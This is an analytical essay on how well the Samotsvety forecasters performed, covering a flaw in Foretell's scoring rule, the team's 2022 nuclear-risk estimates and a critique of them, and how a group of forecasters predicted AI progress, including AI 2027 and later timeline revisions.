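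### A flaw in the scoring rule

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule for a single forecast, but Sempere and Lawsen show that the platform's average of daily scores over the life of a question was not proper, because some questions close early.

The platform divided the sum of a forecaster's daily scores by the number of days the question was actually open. On a question due to last 100 days, forecasts from the first ten days made up a tenth of the final score if the question ran its full length, but all of it if the event happened on day ten and the question closed. Early forecasts therefore counted for far more when the event happened soon than when it never happened.

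In Sempere and Lawsen's example, a question asks whether an event will happen within a year. The event has a 10% chance of happening after exactly two weeks. Otherwise it never happens, and the question stays open for all 52 weeks. A forecaster reports a probability *p* for the first two weeks. If nothing has happened by then, they switch to 0%, which adds no penalty to their score for the other 50 weeks.

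If the event happens, the two weeks are the whole question, and the forecaster scores (1 − *p*)². If it does not, the two weeks are only 2/52 of the question, and the score is (2/52)*p*². The expected score on the 0 to 1 scale is

0.1 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of *p* with the lowest expected score:

*p* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74.

So a forecaster who believes 10% does best by reporting 74%, which lowers the expected score from 0.081 for an honest report to 0.026. Subtracting the crowd's score does not remove the incentive to exaggerate, because a single forecaster has no control over the crowd's score.

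The distortion grows as the early period gets shorter. Sempere and Lawsen also consider an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, and say the best report is 99.86%. This seems to be an arithmetic slip, since their formula gives about 88%. Their conclusion still holds, because 88% is also far from 1%.

They propose dividing by the number of days the question was originally due to stay open. The two weeks would then count for 2/52 whether or not the event happened, and the best forecast to report would again be 10%. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the problem and had raised it with IARPA during the original forecasting tournament, but that other participants had voted against a correction. Good Judgment's superforecasters use a platform with a proper scoring rule.

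Sempere therefore belonged to the winning team and co-wrote the proof that the scoring rule was flawed. This does not show that the team exploited the flaw. Sempere and Lawsen do report that on Good Judgment Open, which had the same problem, forecasts on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office started out too high, as the flaw would encourage. But they doubt that anyone did this deliberately, since people can learn to forecast this way just by treating their scores as feedback.

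In one documented case, a founder put points ahead of accuracy. Foretell asked whether the US government would file an antitrust lawsuit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook between January 2021 and January 2025. Yagudin commented, "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points". He added that a negative answer would probably take years, and by then he would not care about his Foretell predictions. Sempere and Lawsen quote him as an example of a forecaster who had stopped reporting his true probabilities. In a footnote, they say that one of them is on Yagudin's team but does not share his "amoral maximizing perspective to such an extent".

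The question closed in September 2023, when the government sued Amazon. Yagudin beat the median by 0.109, about 11% of his 2021 total in the table. Lifland gained 0.019 on the same question, and Sempere lost 0.027.

The flaw matters only for questions that an event, such as an invasion or a lawsuit, can close early. It does not affect questions about a quantity on a fixed date, such as annual trade with China or the number of members in a union. In the table's 2021 results, questions that an event could have closed early account for 22% of Lifland's total points, about a third of Yagudin's and 10% of Sempere's. Without those points, most of the founders' advantage would remain.

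### Effort and a casual crowd

Skill is harder to separate from effort. In the platform's most recent FAQ, the RAND Forecasting Initiative told participants to expect to spend "several minutes every week" on the site and allowed them to skip questions they felt unable to judge. Samotsvety's founders spent far longer than that on their weekly research and discussion. RAND also noted in the FAQ that the most accurate forecasters update their forecasts more often than average.

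Most participants made very few forecasts. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many members will the Alphabet Workers Union have* (2021), 134 people made 400 forecasts in almost eight months, or about three each. In the Initiative's *Will a G7 country boycott the Beijing 2022 Winter Olympics* (2021), 193 people made 524 forecasts in about four months, or slightly fewer than three each.

The platform's rankings by topic have a similar pattern. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, one ranking had more than 700 people, and ten of the 11 in places 697 to 707 had answered four questions or fewer. In a ranking for AI questions, 11 of the top 17 had answered only one question. The median participant in these rankings did not follow the subject closely.

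Because the platform carried old forecasts forward every day, a diligent user could beat a casual one without better judgement. Suppose two people both start at 40% on an event happening within 100 days. One never returns to the forecast, while the other lowers it steadily to zero as the deadline approaches. If the event does not happen, the first scores 0.32 on the 0 to 2 scale and the second scores about 0.11. That difference of 0.21 comes entirely from regular updating, and it is more than three times Lifland's average advantage in 2021.

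Copying made this worse. Sempere and Lawsen point out that people who copied the crowd to collect a few points rarely came back to update, so the crowd's forecast was slow to reflect news. Anyone who promptly updated their forecasts on the news had an advantage over the crowd.

But forecasts on the platform were public, which tended to shrink the founders' lead, because other users could see what the best forecasters thought and move towards it. BenRoesch made this point in reply to the complaint that tournaments discourage people from sharing information, noting that a forecaster who wrote a misleading explanation still had to show their real probability. If enough users followed the founders, the median forecast improved and the founders' relative scores got worse, even though their own forecasts were as good as before. Nobody has measured how often this happened.

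Serious forecasters fairly often beat a casual crowd. The platform's paid Pro Forecasters did so as a group in 2024, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Samotsvety's lead over the next-best team and the Pros is therefore better evidence of skill than the founders' scores against the median, although some rival teams may have been casual too.

Whether effort should count as skill depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who hires the founders gets both their diligence and their judgement, so for most purposes there is no need to separate them. The distinction matters when diligence helps less with a new question. Checking a statistical agency's latest release gives a forecaster a large advantage in predicting next quarter's trade figures, but there is no similar release for an event that has never happened.

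### Whether the advantage lasts

If the founders won mainly through skill, they should keep winning. Research on other tournaments suggests that forecasting skill persists. Kokotajlo reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters in the IARPA tournament kept their status from one year to the next, with some regression to the mean. Superforecasters were the top 2%, so only about 2% of them would have kept their status if the ranking had been pure luck.

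That 70% probably overstates how much of the skill was individual. The Good Judgment Project teamed its new superforecasters with each other, and good teammates may have helped them stay at the top. Samotsvety's founders may have benefited in the same way, since they worked together in both seasons.

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to study how to identify good forecasters. When few past scores were available, psychological measures, including intelligence tests, helped predict who would do well. As more questions closed, past accuracy became the better predictor. Atanasov and Himmelstein later compared many such measures in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*. Measures that do not use accuracy, such as how often people update or how they score on reasoning tests, had a median correlation of 0.20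 with forecasting accuracy. A correlation of that size accounts for only 4% of the variation in accuracy between people. A long record of scored forecasts is therefore much more useful than a forecaster's qualifications or habits, though luck can still strongly affect a short record.

Winners should usually expect to do less well next time, because a winning score tends to include some good luck that will not repeat. How much less depends on how widely real skill varies. Suppose that the true averages of active forecasters are centred on zero and have a standard deviation of 0.03. Luck adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.02 to an average over 36 questions like Lifland's. Skill then accounts for

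0.03² / (0.03² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.69

of the variance in the scores. The best guess for Lifland's next 36 questions is 69% of his 2021 average, or about −0.045.

The standard deviation of 0.03 for true skill is an assumption. The best guess would be about −0.032 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and about −0.052 with one of 0.04. On these assumptions, between a fifth and a half of Lifland's 2021 margin was luck. His average over both seasons, −0.047, falls between those two guesses, although the 2021 results make up most of that average.

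Across all the questions in the table, the three founders' average advantage rose from 0.031 in 2020 to 0.051 in 2021, instead of falling as expected after the team's first win. Lifland's rose from 0.015 to 0.065, while Sempere's and Yagudin's hardly changed, going from 0.042 to 0.048 and from 0.039 to 0.037, respectively.

Some of that improvement may be due to changes in who else was forecasting. The number of ranked forecasters rose from 152 to 397, and if many of the newcomers were casual users, the median became easier to beat. The Pro Forecasters, who joined the same year and made almost half of the forecasts, would have made it harder to beat. But two of the founders, Sempere and Yagudin, had steady records that are hard to explain without skill or unusual diligence. In early 2022, a client with similar questions could reasonably have expected all three founders to beat the platform's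 median participant again, probably by about 0.03 to 0.05 per question.

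## What kinds of questions were scored

The table sorts the 36 questions from Lifland's 2021 season listed on his score pages at the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They were mainly about China, technology companies and official statistics.

| Subject | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese politics, trade, military activity and reputation | 11 | Total US trade with China in 2022 |
| Measures of AI activity | 7 | AI papers posted online in six months |
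| Technology companies | 7 | Combined revenue of the five largest in six months |
| Semiconductors and computing | 4 | NVIDIA's purchase of the chip designer Arm |
| US work visas | 2 | H-1B visas for staff of the five largest companies |
| Other world events | 5 | A Russian invasion of Ukraine |

Some questions fit more than one row. Fifteen of the 36 mention China, including two of the seven on AI.

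Those seven questions were about how much people were publishing, hiring and writing. Four were about research papers: how many would appear on the preprint site arXiv, how many American papers would have a Chinese co-author, how many of the most cited American papers would have Defense Department funding, and how China would compare with the United States in highly cited work. One was about the number of job advertisements asking for machine learning skills. The other two asked what percentage of American news articles about AI would deal with privacy and security, and what percentage of company press releases about AI would mention ethics.

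None of the seven questions was about what an AI system would be able to do. The closest was a hardware question about whether the United States would have the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2022. A forecaster could do well on all seven by extending a data series and checking how its publisher compiled it, without having any opinion on whether AI would become powerful or dangerous.

Twenty of the 36 questions asked for a quantity, 15 had a yes-or-no answer ("Will NVIDIA acquire Arm by March 31, 2022?") and one asked for a date. For quantities, forecasters divided their probability among ranges set by the platform. An archived example from the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked how many AI papers would appear on arXiv from July to September 2020. It was open from 22 June to 1 October, so forecasters could watch the papers accumulate for most of that time. The crowd finished with 56%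 on the correct range, 10,000 to 12,000.

The questions in the 2020 season were similar. Score pages at the RAND Forecasting Initiative show 13 different questions from that season, including whether India would keep its ban on TikTok until mid-July. Three were about AI, and their answers depended on counts of papers, job advertisements and negative news articles about facial recognition.

Questions about AI products, such as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 in 2023, came after Samotsvety's two well-supported wins. Even in 2024, a topic menu at the Initiative listed four questions on AI, compared with 31 on diplomacy and conflict.

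### How far ahead, and how rare

Half of Lifland's 36 questions closed within 11 months of the first day of the 2021 season, and 34 closed within 21 months. The last two, on trade with China and an antitrust lawsuit, took 29 and 30 months. These figures overstate the typical wait, because the other questions on his list all closed before 2022. The 2020 questions closed faster, with 12 of the 13 closing by the end of October 2020, less than five months after CSET introduced the platform to the public.

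About one question in six concerned a rare event. Two were about whether Chinese forces would fire on a foreign vessel in the South China Sea, one about whether China would seize a feature held by Taiwan, one about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and two about whether the World Health Organization (WHO) would declare a new international health emergency. Russia did invade, and the WHO declared an emergency over mpox in July 2022. Forecasters had some precedent for both, since Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and the WHO had declared six such emergencies since 2009.

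### Breaking large questions into small ones

CSET wanted to answer larger questions, and its *Introducing Foretell* (2020) posed one for the whole project: what would the technology and security landscape look like in 2025? But CSET never put that question to forecasters directly. Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) give two reasons in *Future Indices*: forecasts are most accurate over short periods, and a "landscape" is too complex to observe. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and two colleagues, who wrote that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions".

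Their solution began with three scenarios for 2025, which combined rising or falling tension between the United States and China with a booming or declining AI industry. For each scenario they listed trends that would come first, such as rising tension, and for each trend they chose statistics that forecasters could predict. They then compared the crowd's forecast of each statistic with a projection from past data:

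trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval.

For trade with China in 2021, the crowd expected $505 billion, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the confidence interval, $156 billion, gives a departure from the trend of 0.9 in the direction of more tension. Page and colleagues averaged this with the figures for visas, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace, and got 0.6 for overall tension.

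They did not combine the trends into a number for each scenario. This was possible in principle, but they thought it would magnify the errors from choosing and weighting the statistics, and add no insight. The platform could therefore score a forecast of the trade figures, but not the belief that lower trade makes a particular scenario for 2025 more likely.

That belief is often the hard part. When CSET applied the method to relations between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, nearly half of the participants who expected relations to improve thought a stronger US technology sector would help, but none of those who expected them to stay the same or worsen thought so. Accurate forecasts of the sector's revenue would not have resolved this disagreement.

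The platform's later operators kept this approach. INFER broke questions about the next ten years or more into "shorter-term guideposts", and described the events as otherwise nearly impossible to forecast. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* likewise calls policy issues too big to forecast directly. Forecasters might still have useful opinions about such questions, but the people who ran the platform did not think it could test those opinions.

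### The nuclear estimates of 2022

Samotsvety's nuclear war forecasts were the closest they came in 2022 to forecasting a catastrophe outside AI. Their March estimate of the risk of dying in London starts from a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia within a month. No such exchange has happened, so the forecasters had no past cases to count.

Sempere's model, which Samotsvety published with the estimate, shows one way round this. He used Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has not happened in *n* years has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next year. Counting from 1953, he had 69 years without a Russian nuclear attack, which gives 1/71, or 1.4% a year and 0.12% a month. Because the rule tends to overestimate, he then used his own judgement to halve the monthly figure to about 0.06%.

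J. Peter Scoblic, who wrote about "big" questions with Tetlock and another colleague, published a critique of the estimate on the EA Forum. He is a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America and formerly worked on an arms control treaty for the US Senate. He reluctantly gave his own figures so that readers could see where he and the forecasters differed.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
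|---|---|---|---|
| NATO–Russia nuclear exchange within a year | 0.8% | 1.25% | 1.6 |
| London hit, if there is an exchange | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Informed person fails to leave, if London is hit | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Death, if still in London | 78% | 78% | 1.0 |
| Death within a month | 24 in a million | 370 in a million | 15 |

The largest disagreement is over escalation. If NATO and Russia exchange nuclear weapons, an 18% chance that London is hit implies an 82% chance that it is spared. Scoblic pointed out that strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether anyone can control a nuclear war once it begins, and that this forecast implies high confidence that someone can. London also has the kind of political and command centres that Russian doctrine treats as targets. He cited a head of US Strategic Command who said that the command's annual exercise always ends in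 global nuclear war.

He also criticised the team's facts. Samotsvety had justified a low starting risk partly by citing "new de-escalation methods" since the Cold War, but the page they linked to was about the Washington-Moscow hotline, which dates from 1963. Meanwhile, several arms control treaties had collapsed. He would have started from the risk of conventional war between NATO and Russia, because there are many past confrontations to study. He put the chance of such a war within a year at 5%, and the chance that it would turn nuclear at 25%.

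Yagudin and Sempere replied that their readers were unusually likely to leave London early, which would remove most of the difference in the third row. They also thought Scoblic had started from too high a risk. He had adjusted an earlier estimate of 0.38% a year, which was the arithmetic mean of several forecasts. The geometric mean of odds would have given 0.13%. Scoblic largely accepted both points. Replacing his figure in the third row with the team's 25% lowers his total to about 132 in a million. Yagudin and Sempere said this would put him within their forecasters' range, but the highest forecast in their published figures was 112.5 in a million, slightly below his.

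Neither adjustment affects the second row. On escalation, Yagudin and Sempere argued that forecasters should not answer a hard question with 50% by default. If a nuclear exchange could end in four ways (an accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, or attacks on cities such as London), someone who knew nothing would give each 25%. Scoblic answered that the result depends on how one lists the outcomes. Someone can make escalation look as unlikely as they like by dividing containment into more outcomes, such as containment on one battlefield and containment in one region. He was right, but his own 65% has no firmer basis. He called his figures heavily caveated and quoted another specialist, James Acton, who could not estimate even the order of magnitude after more than 15 years of study.

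### The October update

In October, after Russia had mobilised reservists and annexed more of Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon there at 5.3% within a month and 16% within a year. If Russia did so, they gave a 2.5% chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine in the following month. If it spread, they gave a 14% chance that London would be hit within another month. Multiplying the one-month figure by these two estimates gives about a 0.02% chance of London being hit, compared with 0.012% in March.

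Seven forecasters took part, including Yagudin and Sempere but not Lifland. Their answers to the one-year question ran from 0.5% to 42%. The team dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds.

The forecasters' combined direct estimate of the chance that London would be hit in October was 0.066%, more than three times the product of the step probabilities. The direct estimate should have been lower than the product, because it covered only October while the steps allowed up to a month each. Sempere called a threefold difference fairly normal for events below 1%. If so, small probabilities from this team can vary by a factor of three depending on the question's wording.

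Samotsvety were frank about such problems. They corrected an error in combining the forecasts the day after publication, and about two weeks later warned that the estimates already seemed out of date. One forecaster was uncomfortable because careful use of base rates, normally a "proven technique", was less applicable. Sempere thought the change since March suggested that the earlier forecast had not allowed enough for bad news. Others replied that the March forecast had covered only one month.

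Their update also wrongly lists their critic, Scoblic, as giving a 5% chance of a nuclear exchange within a month. His 5% was for a conventional war within a year. The mistake raises his implied risk of a strike on London nearly fiftyfold, to 3.2% a month, and makes the gap between him and Samotsvety look far wider than it was.

### What a year without nuclear use can test

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in the following year, which is mild evidence for the lower forecasts. Someone who said 5% had given this outcome a 95% chance, and Samotsvety had given it 84%, so it favours the 5% forecast by 0.95/0.84, or 1.13 to 1. Between the team's lowest and highest individual forecasts, 0.5% and 42%, it favours the lower by only 1.7 to 1. If Russia had used a nuclear weapon, that would have favoured the 42% forecast over the 0.5% one by 84 to 1.

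The test is even weaker for smaller probabilities. Samotsvety's March figures imply a 0.8% annual chance of a NATO–Russia exchange, and Scoblic's imply 1.25%. A year without an exchange favours the lower figure by only 1.005 to 1. If both forecasts stayed constant, it would take about 500 such years for the evidence to favour Samotsvety by 10 to 1.

As with the Three Gorges Dam question, forecasters who disagree widely about a small probability get almost the same platform score when the event does not happen. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative repeatedly asked whether Russia would test or use a nuclear weapon in the next month. Two users' pages show three scores on these questions from late 2022 and early 2023, all within 0.004 of the median participant's score.

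Scoring rules and wagers can work for forecasts about a single nuclear weapon used in Ukraine, because many people would survive to score the forecasts and settle the bets. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore goes too far in *Ukraine Post #8* when he calls these methods "essentially useless" for nuclear war. Forecasters can also test small probabilities by pooling forecasts. If 500 independent events are each given a 1% chance, about five should happen. But this test needs hundreds of rare-event questions, and Lifland's list has six.

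### A question about AI takeover

A forecast of AI takeover by 2100 has these difficulties, and people might also disagree about whether it had come true. Open Philanthropy observes that turning a vague expectation into a precise forecast can take substantial skill and effort, especially over long periods. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but if AI systems ran most companies and ministries while people formally kept the right to overrule them, some forecasters would call it a takeover and others would not.

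| | Lifland's 36 questions | Nuclear use in Ukraine within a year | AI takeover by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Half closed within 11 months, all within 30 | 12 months | 78 years from the 2022 estimate |
| Base rate | Past data or similar events for most questions | No use in war since 1945 | No past case, and no agreed set of similar events |
| Feedback | 36 results in two and a half years | One result, informative mainly if Russia used a weapon | No final result before 2100 unless a takeover happens |
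| Clarity of resolution | Mostly published statistics and public events | Clear in most cases | Depends on what counts as a takeover and as misaligned AI |

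## How these forecasters did on questions about AI progress

Several contests have scored forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do. Those questions are closer to the takeover question than Foretell's questions about the number of AI papers. Among Samotsvety's members, only Lifland seems to have a substantial public record on them. He reviewed that record in mid-2022, and it is much less impressive than his record on Foretell.

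### Lifland's two AI contests

The forecasting company Hypermind ran a contest called Arising Intelligence, in which people predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on benchmarks (standard tests) in each year from 2022 to 2025. Lifland finished 70th of 146 in 2022. He had finished first of 397 on Foretell the season before.

Lifland missed badly on two questions, one about MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and one about MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley researcher who commissioned the questions, compared the crowd's forecasts for June 2022 with the results. The crowd expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, the crowd expected 57.1%, and the best model reached 67.5%. Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had both "badly underestimated" progress.

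Lifland could be so wrong and still finish near the middle because nearly everyone made the same mistake. Foretell's scores are also relative, so his first place there shows only that he was less wrong than his rivals. He could have finished first even if all of them had misjudged the subject.

He gave two main reasons for the misses. He had not allowed for how many more researchers would start working on language models after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, or for how quickly they would find easy improvements. He had also given too little weight to how quickly AI systems had mastered earlier language benchmarks such as SuperGLUE, where they passed human performance in about 18 months. The second mistake is more worrying for anyone relying on his general skill, because good forecasters are supposed to be good at finding and using base rates like that.

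The other contest was Forecasting AI Progress, which Metaculus ran with Open Philanthropy. Lifland placed 15th overall, which he called "not great" given how few people answered each question (typically 26 to 100). He thought the contest mainly tested whether people could extend a trend and put a sensible range around it. In at least one round, he forgot that the number of papers on arXiv varies with the season. Foretell had also asked about paper counts, so a strong result on Foretell did not guarantee a strong result on similar questions elsewhere.

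Lifland had no visible advantage in either contest like the one he had on Foretell. These results don't show that he is bad at forecasting AI, though. Hypermind had scored only a handful of questions by 2022, and with so few questions, luck can easily put a good forecaster in the middle of the ranking.

Lifland's wider Metaculus record suggests that his weakness is in numerical forecasts, which include forecasts of benchmark scores and arrival dates. These forecasts were too narrow, and extreme outcomes happened more often than he expected. His yes-or-no forecasts were well calibrated, and nearly all those he made with more than 95% confidence were right.

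### The olympiad gold medal

The MATH result also led Lifland to move his median date for an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think won gold in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Lifland's first date was 22 years too late and his revised date was eight.

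A median is only the date by which a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance, so an early arrival does not prove the forecast wrong. If we assume that Lifland gave the event the same chance every year, a median 25 years away implies roughly an 8% chance within the first three years, and a median 11 years away implies roughly 17%. His revision therefore about doubled the probability he gave to what actually happened, but the probability was still low.

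He made a smaller change to his forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. His median moved from about 2060 to about 2050, and his probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from a little over 10% to about 20%. He called his method for turning surprising benchmark results into forecasts "very brittle", because he had no clear model of which abilities AI still lacked.

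No similar scored record seems to exist for Yagudin, Sempere or the other members. Sempere now writes the newsletter of Sentinel, a group that monitors global risks, and some of the group's forecasts will soon be testable. In April 2026, for example, Sempere (2026) reported that Sentinel's forecasters estimated a 14% chance of a cyberattack or campaign causing more than $15 billion of damage within a year, partly because of new AI models. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 25%. For now, almost all the evidence on how well Samotsvety forecasts AI is about one of its founders, although eleven members contributed to the takeover estimate.

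### AI 2027

Lifland's most detailed set of AI forecasts is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario he helped to write three years later. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and rapidly become superhuman. His four co-authors included Scott Alexander, who had praised Samotsvety highly in 2022. The five chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year. Their median estimates were later, since each also saw a large chance that these developments would take much longer.

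In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's many numerical predictions with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They got 75% when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, but considered that a worse measure. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their main estimate to about 75%.

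The scenario's largest error was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at around $20 billion rather than $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

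One result depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length, in human working time, of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete at least 80% of the time. This length grew 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

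The authors graded themselves and had to decide how to weight dozens of unlike predictions. But the grade is not very flattering, since they found that their scenario ran too fast. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would start about 32 months after publication instead of 21, and would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This was a fairly small error for a scenario that many readers found extreme, and it was in the opposite direction to Lifland's 2022 errors.

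### Superforecasters, experts and everyone else

Lifland's results are easier to judge beside those of others who forecast AI over the same years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential and catastrophic risks. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, reports that 169 superforecasters and experts took part. When the institute later scored the short-run questions, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%.

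The experts therefore did better, giving the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the other group gave it, but neither group did well. Lifland's revised median of 2033, made the same year, implies a better forecast than either group's if the chance is roughly equal each year, as assumed above.

Forecasts over shorter periods were much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts for AI in 2025 with what happened, and Lifland and Kokotajlo give the survey's figures for SWE-bench Verified.

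| Best score at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 88% | 81% |

Respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, too low on two other benchmarks and too high on one. Their largest error was on earnings, where they expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of what they did. A follow-up survey covers 2026 and can't be fully scored until the year ends.

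The longer-range forecasts that people made during 2025 have turned out worse. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it by less, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

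| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks using AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
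| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was especially poor. His August 2025 forecast for the end of 2026 was lower than the 40% that the survey's respondents had already predicted for the end of 2025. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of success on famous mathematics problems by December 2027.

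Todd's ranking of the groups is more credible because it agrees with the 2022 tournament, but it is rough, since he mostly compares medians with outcomes and doesn't calculate a score for each group. Todd also explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Many forecasters, including him, guessed somewhere between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who underestimated the trend was likely to be too low on nearly every question, so the misses in the table have much in common.

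He also describes a mistake anyone could make with benchmarks, which is to assume that steady progress adds the same number of points to a low score each time. Progress often multiplies a low score instead, so the same improvement that takes a score from 2% to 4% would take it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

Superforecasters did worse than specialists on questions about AI, and half of Samotsvety's members are superforecasters. Lifland, who is not a superforecaster but has worked on AI forecasting for years, was closer in 2025 than most superforecasters. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. That range comes from the scenario's own authors, so it is not an independent assessment.

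### Which way the errors ran

Todd's title could give the impression that people always underestimate AI. Over a longer period the record is more mixed.

In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall. The progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 then surprised most experts, according to a post that Kelsey Piper helped to draft.

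Forecasters on Metaculus tended to underestimate AI performance on benchmarks and overestimate the number of AI papers. Among 69 resolved questions on AI progress from 2021 to 2023, 32 were about benchmarks, many of them in computer vision. The result was better than the site's median forecast on 20 of these, worse on 11 and equal on one, though most of the differences were small. The site's forecast was too high on 15 of 17 questions about the number of AI papers.

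Company leaders have often been too optimistic about AI progress. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger, a site that grades prominent public predictions, had settled five and marked four as missed. Three of the misses were by Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who each expected more from AI in 2025 than the site judged had happened. Five hand-picked predictions are weak evidence, but they fit Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

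In 2022, a reader argued that human-level AI would probably arrive sooner than forecasters expected, since other events kept doing so. Lifland replied that two benchmarks were not much evidence, and that an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak signs of the opposite error. His reply was reasonable at the time, but forecasters' errors since then have been in the direction the reader predicted.

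### New dates in 2026

Lifland's forecasts for advanced AI have changed a lot. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* gives his medians from December 2024 and April 2025. The other figures in the table come from his 2022 review and the AI Futures Project, the group he and Kokotajlo now write for. The milestones differ, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Lifland's forecast |
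|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | Transformative AI | Median about 2050 |
| December 2024 | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2032 |
| April 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | Median 2031 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | Median in the early 2030s |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |

The dates moved in both directions. Around the start of 2026 the *AI 2027* team moved them later, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027". That overstates the change, because 2027 had been the team's most likely year and Lifland's median for superhuman coding had already been 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late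 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident. The largest change came less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that in 2027 an AI company would probably reach the point where it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

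Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues converted this to a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which is close to 2^0.8. In August, even their model's most aggressive forecast, based on Kokotajlo's assumptions, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

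So if METR is right, the model failed an important test within three months. But METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At 1.3, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only about 1.2 times, and the authors would have had much less reason to change their dates.

Sentinel also changed its dates. In April 2026, it gave five forecasters' medians for when AI will be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. These were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, with a middle value of 2031. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the group had moved its date to about 2028 by November. Sentinel and the AI Futures Project are separate groups, but Sempere and Lifland co-founded Samotsvety and follow much of the same evidence, so agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams.

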